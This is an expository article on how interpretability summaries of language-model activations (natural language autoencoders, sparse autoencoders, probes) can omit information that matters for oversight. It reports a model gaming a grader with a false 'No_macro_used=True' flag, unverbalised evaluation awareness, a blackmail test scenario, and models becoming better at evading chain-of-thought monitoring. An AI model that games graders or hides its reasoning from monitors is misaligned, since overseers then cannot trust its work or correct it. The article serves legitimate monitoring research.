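# What summaries of a model's internal states leave out, and when that matters for oversight

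## Reading a model's internal state through a summary

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, computes with them, and converts the result back into text. Overseers of these models (the developer's staff, outside auditors, and sometimes another model working for them) have mostly relied on the prompt, the answer, and the chain of thought, which is the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Increasingly, they also read descriptions of the numbers in between. People can't interpret thousands of raw values by eye, so another tool converts them into a few concept labels, a list of words, or a paragraph of English. A summary is any human-readable output that an overseer reads in place of the numbers. Because a summary is smaller than the state it describes, it can leave out information that the model holds.

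### From a prompt to an activation

A rhyming couplet shows what the numbers that make up a model's internal state can contain. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model's usual second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

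The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; punctuation marks and the line break count as tokens too. Each token starts out as a fixed list of numbers, typically several thousand of them. The list then passes through the model's layers, a stack of processing steps that run one after another. At each layer the model reads the list for a token, brings in information from the lists of earlier tokens, computes an update and adds it:

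h(l+1) = h(l) + u(l)

Here h(l) is the list for one token as it enters layer l, and u(l) is what that layer adds. Researchers call this list the residual stream. An activation is the list at one layer for one token, so a prompt of twelve tokens in a model with sixty layers yields 720 activations before the model generates any text. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

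At the line break after "grab it", Opus 4.6 has not yet written the second line. Its next word will be "His", which could begin almost any line. The prompt mentions a carrot but no rabbit. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The text their tool generated from the activation at the line break repeatedly mentions a rabbit, seven words before the model writes it. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, had also found "rabbit" among the candidate rhymes present at the end of the first line.

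### What the model represents, what it uses, and what a monitor can read

An activation represents content if some method could recover that content from it. This doesn't establish that the model uses the content. To show that it does, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

For the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the text from the line break and rewrote it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". A second model, which they had trained to turn such texts back into activations, converted both versions. The difference between the two results, Δ, is a direction in the space of activations that runs roughly from rabbit to mouse. They added it to the real activation at the line break and nowhere else:

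h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push relative to the size of the original activation. When α was large enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. So the model uses what it represents there, at least in part. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled. When the researchers replaced the activation instead of pushing it, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 did not change. They suggest that the plan may have more influence at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activation may have been a poor copy.

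A model can also have information available when it chooses an answer and not act on it. In another of their cases, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to calculate the result with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The researchers traced the answer with attribution graphs, a technique that estimates how strongly each internal component influences a given output. They found one component for "ends in 92", which came from the tool, and another for "ends in 91", which came from a sum the model had worked out before calling the tool and which prevailed. A summary listing both numbers would have been accurate but would not have shown which one determined the answer.

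The information a monitor can read depends on the tool as well as the model. The model could represent "rabbit" at the line break, and use it, and the summary could still omit it. A summary can also contain a confabulation, which is a claim that is untrue of the activation or its context. For example, the summary text for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. An overseer can often catch a confabulation about the prompt by checking the prompt, but an omission gives them no claim to check.

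### The kinds of summary, and how a probe differs

Four kinds of summary are in common use.

- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries, or features, from a learned dictionary, and the overseer reads the short labels that people or models have given to those features. Among the labels active in Claude Mythos Preview during some episodes of misbehaviour, according to the newsletter writer akulakov, in *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, were "concealment" and "avoiding suspicion".
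- The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe it as a way of reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers.
- A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is the tool behind the rabbit example. It consists of a verbaliser, which writes a short text from an activation, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.
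- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer free-form questions about an activation, for instance whether the monitored model has recognised a test.

A probe is simpler: it is a small classifier trained on activations to test for one thing chosen in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains the idea with an imaginary model of three neurons. A researcher records the three values while the model processes material about cats, averages them, and compares new activations with that average to get a score for "cat". Nobody would take a low score as evidence about dogs, because the probe is known to test only for cats. An NLA text has no such stated scope. It might mention cats, dogs, a grader or the rhyme scheme, so a reader can easily assume it would have mentioned something just because it could have.

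### The macro flag

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, before its deployment in 2026, illustrates why overseers want such texts. During training, the model received a task that prohibited macros (named shortcuts that expand into longer stretches of code). It wrote a script that used one anyway and defined a variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top. The model wrote nothing about a grader or about misleading one, but the NLA texts for this passage, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe them, contained explicit reasoning about a presumed grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead it.

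A careful reader could have caught the broken rule without access to activations, since the macro and the false flag are in the same script. But the script doesn't show why the flag was there. It might be left over from an earlier version that had no macro, or it might be there to fool whatever scored the work. A developer would respond to those two possibilities quite differently, and only the NLA text pointed to one of them.

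It is unclear how far to trust that pointer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement for general readers, says that NLAs "revealed" the model thinking about how to avoid detection. The technical paper uses "suggest", which fits the evidence better because a language model generates the text, and there is no record of what the activation "really" meant to check it against.

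The paper offers some support from a toy version of the problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA texts did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in those texts, converted the change into a direction, and added it at a single token. This made odd answers more frequent than adding a random direction did. The edit contained no instruction to prefer odd numbers, so the result is hard to explain as the effect of simply planting a word. It suggests that the texts had picked up something the model was acting on. However, small changes to the prompt altered the effect, and it did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment also used a different model from the macro case,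 so it supports the method more than the reading of that case.

Suppose the NLA text had described the script's syntax and the task format but had not mentioned the grader. The text would still have been plausible, so the reader would have had no reason to look further. Nor could the reader have told from the text why the grader was missing. The model might not have represented a grader at all. It might have represented one, but the verbaliser, which is limited to fewer than 500 tokens per activation, described other things instead. The information might also have been at a different token or layer, or in a form the verbaliser cannot put into words.

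In one of Anthropic's safety tests, set in a simulated office, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair. The test measures whether the model resorts to blackmail. In some runs, Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test, which is an instance of evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each response, generated an NLA text for each token, and counted the response as aware if any of the texts referred to a test. This procedure flagged fewer responses than reading the transcripts did, though here an overseer could still use the transcripts to find what the NLA texts missed. Sampling explains part of the shortfall, since a response ran to several thousand tokens and the remark about testing took up few of them. But the texts for tokens right beside the remark also didn't mention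 testing, which sampling doesn't explain.

### Why overseers rely more on internals

In many cases the transcript is still the best evidence available. A transcript monitor is a person or model that reads only the monitored model's input and output text, including any written reasoning. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, led an outside investigation and said the work would have been much harder without the agents' written reasoning (Infobae, *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar*, 2026).

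That kind of monitoring depends on models writing down what matters, and in 2026 developers documented cases where models had not. Interpretability tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing so, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, "not always verbalized". Content that a model represents but does not state in its output or written reasoning is called unverbalised.

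Training can make a model's written reasoning a less faithful summary of its internal state. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error in which Anthropic exposed Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the training signal in around 8% of episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable, regardless of what it then does.

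The newest Claude models also seem to need the written steps less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post from December, Lindsey (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is open to all users. But the finding concerns ability, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps may still write them out most of the time.

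OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to its system card, as quoted by Infobae, Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models; Lindsey names Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the comparison. In one evaluation, telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning led it to write less. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only tool calls, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

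The same tests also measured controllability, a model's ability to shape its reasoning text on request. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking altered it as instructed only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% of the time, while Astra's rate was 60.9%. Controllability differs from monitorability, which is how well a reader of that text can tell what the model is doing. A model with high controllability could evade monitoring, but a high score doesn't show that it does.

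There are reasons not to overstate the decline. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that Astra cannot yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems, though it is improving. OpenAI also counted roughly half as many higher-severity misalignment flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but the lower count could mean either that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor caught less. The decline has not reversed since. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

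OpenAI writes in the Astra system card that it is investigating activation monitoring as one of the alternatives to relying on visible reasoning alone. Lindsey similarly cites the loss of monitorability as a reason to improve and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

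## Why a summary must leave something out

Reports from tools that inspect activations can still be incomplete, because the overseer reads a description of the activation and not the activation itself. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft from October, offers a definition that shows how much such a description can establish. The definition covers anything a monitor might read, whether that is a transcript, an activation, a probe's score or a paragraph of English.

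### What a monitor's input can settle

Let π stand for one forward pass, meaning a single run of the model: its weights, the text it reads and everything it computes. Let A(π) be the set of claims that are true of that run, from "the user asks about trademarks" to "the model plans to end the line on 'rabbit'". A monitor sees only some input X(π), and many different runs could have produced the same input. It can be certain of a claim only if the claim holds in all of them:

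A_X(x) = ⋂ { A(π′) : X(π′) = x }

In words, an observation x settles the claims that are true of every forward pass that would produce x.

Suppose one monitor reads an activation h and another reads a summary s, which some tool computes from h. Every run that produces h also produces s, so the runs compatible with s include all those compatible with h, and usually others whose activations have the same summary. A claim is settled only if it holds in every compatible run. Any claim settled by s is therefore also settled by h (A_s ⊆ A_h), but some claims settled by h may not be settled by s.

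Suppose one user asks about trademark compliance and another about copyright compliance, and the model's activations differ accordingly. If a tool describes both as "a request for help with legal compliance", a reader can learn the general topic from the summary but not which area of law the user asked about.

An NLA's verbaliser samples its words, so it can write different texts for the same activation. Ten texts may together mention things that one omits, but the random sampling adds no information about the run, so even together they can't settle a question that the activation leaves open. Most evidence makes an answer more or less likely without settling it. The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, applies a similar limit to this weaker evidence. It implies that a summary carries no more information than the activation does about anything the overseer wants to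 know.

The loss is usually large. Each activation in the Qwen model that Denamganaï studied has 3,584 numbers, or about 57,000 bits at 16 bits per number. A text of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 8,600 bits, and readable English carries far less. Much of an activation's numerical precision is probably noise, so this comparison overstates how much meaning is lost. Still, many different activations must be summarized by the same text.

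By the same reasoning, adding a summary of activations to a transcript can improve a monitor's judgment only on claims that the transcript leaves open. The transcript already settles some claims, such as what the user asked. It often leaves open what the model plans or intends, and it leaves open secrets that developers have trained into the model and that never come up in the conversation. Activation oracles have recovered some of these secrets. A monitor that reads only activations can do worse than one that reads the transcript, because an activation need not encode every detail of the prompt. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that a language model judging from another model's reasoning trace can detect that the other model relied on a hint only when evidence of this appears in the trace.

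π includes the weights, which matters here because the text a fixed model has read determines its activations. Anyone who could rerun that model exactly would learn nothing new from seeing them. The transcript leaves claims open because it is compatible with many different models, including ones with quite different aims.

The definition also doesn't account for the reader's ability. Denamganaï notes that a reader with limited computing power may get more from the text than from the activation itself. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found a similar effect with documents in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a piece of prose or the native language of an essay's writer. Under almost all of the 32 phrasings, it answered more accurately from NLA texts about its own activations than from the document.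 The verbaliser never saw the document, but it described things that Qwen3-8B had represented but could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the document alone. So a summary can greatly help a weak reader even though it adds no information.

### Absent concepts, missing particulars, missing roles

The simplest kind of loss is when a concept does not appear in the summary at all. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on twelve models, each further trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The word appeared in the NLA texts at only 14% to 27% of token positions, so an overseer who read the text for one random position would usually not see it. Some of these gaps may not be losses, since a model need not represent its secret at every token. In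 similar models, Bazzani and Mossing found the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. The twelve-model test also used verbalisers from the original models rather than the secret-keeping copies, which may have lowered the rate.

A summary can also name the concept but omit particulars such as who, what or how much. Bazzani and Mossing produced this effect by accident when they tried to make NLA texts more truthful by penalising false claims throughout training. One test passage announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed it at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty accurately described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university, but didn't mention Cornell. The activation at that token may no longer have held the name, in which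 case the loss came before the summary. Bazzani and Mossing then limited the penalty to a short final phase of training, which made claims more accurate with only a slight increase in vagueness.

Readers can also lose details that a summary includes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA texts for their themes, because claims about themes are true more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, their NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The advice is sensible, but an overseer who follows it will also discount details that are correct.

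Third, a summary can leave out a concept's role, meaning whether the model believes it, plans it or has merely come across it. For the rigged code tool, the NLA texts referred to deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered a discrepancy and was not planning to deceive anyone, because the references appeared at the token where the model gave its answer and not before. A reader who saw the word "deception" without knowing where it occurred could easily have concluded the opposite. The researchers' test for evaluation awareness had a similar problem. It flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the concept was present as the topic of the work.

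In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured how often NLA texts state a role. They collected unexpected behaviours from open models and looked for the causes by editing the prompts and rerunning the models. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

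For 479 edits that changed a behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues searched the NLA texts for a statement that the edited feature caused it. The texts almost always described both the feature and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link in only three cases, or 0.6%. Searching the texts from every token, rather than only the tokens a predictor model had selected, raised the figure to 1.2%. A language model judged the texts, so these numbers are approximate, but the gap is too wide for judging errors to explain much of it. The predictor was also no better at working out which edits would matter when it had access to SAEs, NLAs or activation oracles than when it read the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the tools fail to report the causal link or whether a single activation does not contain it. The link may instead lie in the weights that connect one activation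 to the next.

### What a reconstruction score rewards

Training explains some of these omissions. An NLA learns by trying to rebuild activations from text, and developers measure its success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, h̄ is the average activation, and E denotes an average over many activations. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained scored 0.6 to 0.8.

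Set the total variance, the denominator, to 1. Suppose a concept adds a vector v to an activation whenever it is present, with a squared length of 0.05, and that it is present in one activation in 1,000, independently of everything else. Its share of the variance is

p(1 − p)‖v‖² = 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00005

A concept may account for only 0.00005 of the variance in a model's activations. An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 leaves 0.2 of the variance unexplained, which is 4,000 times as much. If its verbaliser stopped mentioning the concept, the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.79995. Reducing the remaining error by 1% would raise the score 40 times as much as reporting the concept does. A developer who looked only at the score could not notice the omission.

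But this is an average over all activations, and omitting the concept matters more on the rare activation where it is present. Suppose everything else leaves the usual error of 0.2 there. Omitting the concept raises the error to about 0.25, and naming it lowers the error by a fifth, back to 0.2, provided that the reconstructor can turn the name into the right vector. Bazzani and Mossing's training method compares eight texts for the same activation, so a text that names the concept can earn a higher reward however rare the concept is.

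Rarity mainly reduces the verbaliser's chances to learn to mention a concept. The training runs covered 128,000 activations (500 steps of 256), so a concept present in one in 1,000 would come up about 128 times. Each time, training could reinforce a mention of the concept only if at least one of the eight texts included it. The texts also have a length limit, so naming the concept has to reduce the error by more than anything else the verbaliser could have written in that space.

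NLAs sometimes report content absent from their training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training) from invented research documents, and then learned to exploit those biases. They trained an NLA for it on generic text that included none of the documents. The NLA's texts still described the behaviour as exploiting known biases, and sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study. This is good evidence that reconstruction training does not filter out everything rare. However, the NLA started as a copy of the model under study, so it had inherited knowledge of the documents. It would not have this advantage with a concept that the model learned later.

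A missing role is harder to fix this way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction compares vectors without checking whether the text's claims are true. They imagine a text with two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the verbaliser could drop the second, or replace it with a false account that leads to a similar vector, without lowering its score.

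Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence that points partly the other way. Deleting true claims from NLA texts harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the trend was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all those claims concerned the input text, not the model's processing, and that false claims close to the topic also mattered more than unrelated ones. One would expect this if the reconstructor responds to closeness of topic and not to truth. Their view also fits Denamganaï's experiment, in which a reconstructor only slightly favoured true texts over copies with one false claim. These results show that a high FVE is weak evidence that NLA texts get roles right, not that the texts usually get them wrong.

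Longer training does not reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures of usefulness improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the texts became less useful for identifying the technique behind a maths answer and when a passage was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training may have replaced content useful to an auditor with content more useful for rebuilding the activation. But recovery of secret words kept improving for most of training, so for that task the verbaliser may only have needed more training.

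### When the loss matters

A summary that preserved every distinction in an activation would be about as hard to read as the activation, so losing information is not in itself a flaw. Whether the loss matters depends on the decision the overseer has to make. The missing detail does no harm if all the runs that would produce the same summary call for the same decision. For example, "a request for help with legal compliance" is enough to send a conversation to the legal team, but not to check whether the model cited the right statute.

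A text that is adequate for one decision may be misleading for another. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, Gemma had to write an introduction to a video titled "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented a story about the actor's secret charity work. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" made the charity story disappear, so the story depended on that word. The NLA text at "Crew" described a 1960s television show, which would be good enough for sorting scripts by subject. The predictor, however, had to judge whether changing the word would change the story. It gave this a probability of 0.34 from the transcript alone and lowered its estimate to 0.20 after consulting the NLA texts.

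## Concept dictionaries and their labels

Researchers have studied these losses most closely in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which give the overseer a list of concept labels. Content can be lost when the SAE splits an activation into features, and again when a person or, more often, another language model labels each feature.

### How an SAE splits an activation

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes an SAE's work in three steps. The SAE first encodes the activation h, which means that it computes one number for every feature in its dictionary. It then keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Finally, it rebuilds the activation by adding up the features that remain:

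ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here d_i is the direction the SAE learned for feature i, f_i is that feature's strength on this activation, and b is a constant vector. The dictionary size m is typically 16,384 to 262,144 (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *DECODE*), and usually fewer than 1% of the strengths are above zero.

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make this loss small:

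loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets its weight. In early SAEs, S(f) was the sum of the feature strengths. In the JumpReLU design, which sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero, S(f) is the number of features still active. The TopK design needs no penalty because k already limits how many features are active. Without some limit, a dictionary with more entries than the activation has numbers could reconstruct every activation and still be unreadable.

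The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not measure whether features are meaningful to people, so a feature matches a human concept only when that concept helps reconstruct activations using few features. This is often the case, which explains the early enthusiasm for SAEs.

A new feature has only an index number. To label it, researchers collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and ask a language model, the explainer, what they have in common. If a feature fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the explainer might write "mathematics". If it fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the label should be about typos. A second model, the scorer, then uses the label to predict where the feature will fire in new text, and the label's score depends on how accurate those predictions are.

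### From one activation to five labels

In the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson give an example in which such a list leaves out the important fact. A user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and an assistant answers 95 instead of 88. They ran this exchange through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and applied an SAE to the activations in its middle layer. The strongest features concerned arithmetic statements, digits and numbering systems. An overseer who read the top five labels would learn that the conversation was about numbers, but not that the answer was wrong.

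Suppose the SAE has 16,384 features and keeps 50 for each token. If the activation represents "this answer is wrong", that content could be lost at any of these points:

1. The dictionary has no feature for wrong answers, so the content ends up in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, which the overseer never sees.
2. There is such a feature, but a more specific one fires in its place.
3. The feature responds too weakly to be among the 50.
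4. It is among the 50 but not among the five strongest.
5. It is among the five, but its label says "answers to questions".

The researchers also trained an SAE on activations averaged over each turn, and its strongest feature did concern incorrect answers in number puzzles. So Qwen represented something about the error, although the example does not show where the ordinary SAE lost it. Averaging also shortens the list. At 50 features per token, a 200-token turn produces 10,000 feature activations, compared with 50 for the averaged turn.

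The shorter list leaves out some detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with those features, compared with 95% with the ordinary ones, which often name specific phrases. An overseer who wants both the theme and the specific details would need both lists.

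### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the reconstruction error has a good deal of structure, so an overseer cannot safely dismiss it as noise. They applied SAEs to about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tried to predict each error vector from the activation with a linear formula. The formula typically explained about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. They infer that the activation space has large regions that the SAE mostly fails to learn.

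Larger dictionaries had less total error than smaller ones but did poorly on mostly the same passages. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the formula could not predict stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew. The model also makes some use of the missing content. When Engels and colleagues put imperfect reconstructions back into the model, its predictions got worse, and both parts of the error contributed in proportion to their size. These results don't identify the missing content. Some of it may be irrelevant to an overseer, but an overseer can't check this using the SAE.

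As with NLAs, representing a concept that is rare in the training text does little to lower the average error, so the dictionary may have no feature for it. Engels and colleagues cite work by Templeton and others at Anthropic, who found that whether an SAE learns a feature for a particular chemical element, city, animal or food depends predictably on how often it occurs.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, report an extreme case from synthetic data, where researchers know the 128 true features in advance. A training method that sets targets for how often features should fire recovered all 128 when the targets covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9% when they did not. Researchers don't know the true features of real activations, so this result shows how sensitive SAEs can be to frequency but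 can't be used to estimate how many concepts a real SAE misses. The survey also describes methods that sample rare material more heavily. These should help when a developer knows which rare material matters, which is less likely for a behaviour that nobody has anticipated.

### When a general feature stays silent

A feature can be in the dictionary and have a sensible label, yet not activate when its concept is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces one cause, called feature absorption, to the sparsity penalty.

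Suppose a model represents the word "short" as the sum of two directions, s for "starts with S" and w for the word itself. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE can rebuild this activation perfectly in two ways:

- with separate features: h = 1 · s + 1 · w, for a total strength of 2
- with one merged feature: h = √2 · (s + w)/√2, for a total strength of about 1.41

The squared error is zero in both cases, but the merged feature incurs a smaller penalty. In a TopK SAE, it also frees a slot for another feature. So training favours a "short" feature that includes the direction for S, and a "starts with S" feature that fires on other S words but not on "short". In a toy model with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one could fire only alongside another.

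Real models can also represent and use a property when the feature that seems to track it doesn't fire. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 fires on most words that begin with S, but on "short" feature 1085, which detects variants of that word, fires instead. Feature 1085's component in the direction for S is only about a fifth as large as feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing feature 1085 sharply reduced Gemma's ability to name the word's first letter. When just the S component was taken out beforehand, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. So Gemma represented and used the first letter of "short" even though feature 6510 didn't fire.

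Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, illustrates absorption with a feature that fires on 95% of words starting with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. It also adds a measure of partial absorption, which the original test missed. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, appears to reduce absorption substantially, but researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts.

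The harm depends on how an overseer uses the features. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for deception and a more specific one for faking test results. An overseer who reads every label will see the specific one, but one who has set an alert on "deception" may get no alert. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude more generally that an inactive feature is not evidence that the information is absent.

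Features can fail to fire for reasons other than absorption. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling the ones that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so poor imitation explains little of the result.

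About 6% of the tested features were unreliable, but Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 they started with. They excluded features that fired too rarely and features that often stopped firing when the excerpt was shortened. Rare concepts and concepts that depend on long context are among those an overseer would most want to know about.

### Labels that are too broad or wrong

Automatic labelling began in 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the individual neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to the summary in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), the explanations scored 0.15 on average, about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored above 0.8, and the explanations tended to be too general. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which retested 300 of the best-scoring explanations, notes that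 a score above 0.8 meant only that, by GPT-4's estimate, the explanation covered most of the neuron's strongest responses. In that paper's own tests, most mistakes involved explanations about form, such as spelling, because GPT-3.5 had no direct access to the characters in each token.

SAE features are generally easier to label than neurons, but their labels have the same faults. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". They also found a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms. It detected the phrase almost perfectly in English but did not fire at all on the French translation, which an overseer would have no reason to suspect from the label.

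While designing their test, Tian and colleagues found that adding the automatic descriptions to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

Kim and colleagues point out that when one language model writes a label and another grades it, both can make the same mistake, and there is no independent answer to check the label against. They distinguish labels that miss a pattern in the wording from labels that miss the topic, domain or tone. Their remedy is to have three explainers label each feature, score the labels in three ways, and send doubtful cases to a person. Agreement among the explainers is some reassurance, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect shared biases. They also cite a finding that language models can coordinate to write deceptive labels.

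A good average score does not prove that an SAE's features reflect what the model learned. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, one study trained SAEs on models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and in several settings their features scored about as well as those from trained models.

### What a plain probe can find

These failures would matter less if no method could recover the missing content. Comparisons with plain probes, which work directly on the activation, test this. If a probe detects something that a detector built from SAE features misses, the activation contained information that the dictionary did not preserve in usable form.

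In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of this kind for harmful intent. They wanted a detector that would recognise harmful requests even when accompanied by a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to comply. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

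A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Detectors that combined about 20 features could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. Adding the harmful prompts to that training made no significant difference, so a lack of relevant examples was probably not the whole problem.

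The most direct measurement of lost content came from a probe on the rebuilt activation ĥ. On prompts like those in training, it scored only 0.002 below the probe on the original activation. On the unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 below with the standard SAE and 0.039 below with the chat-trained one. It misranked roughly one pair in 20 with the standard SAE and one in 25 with the chat-trained one, compared with about one in 1,000 for the original probe.

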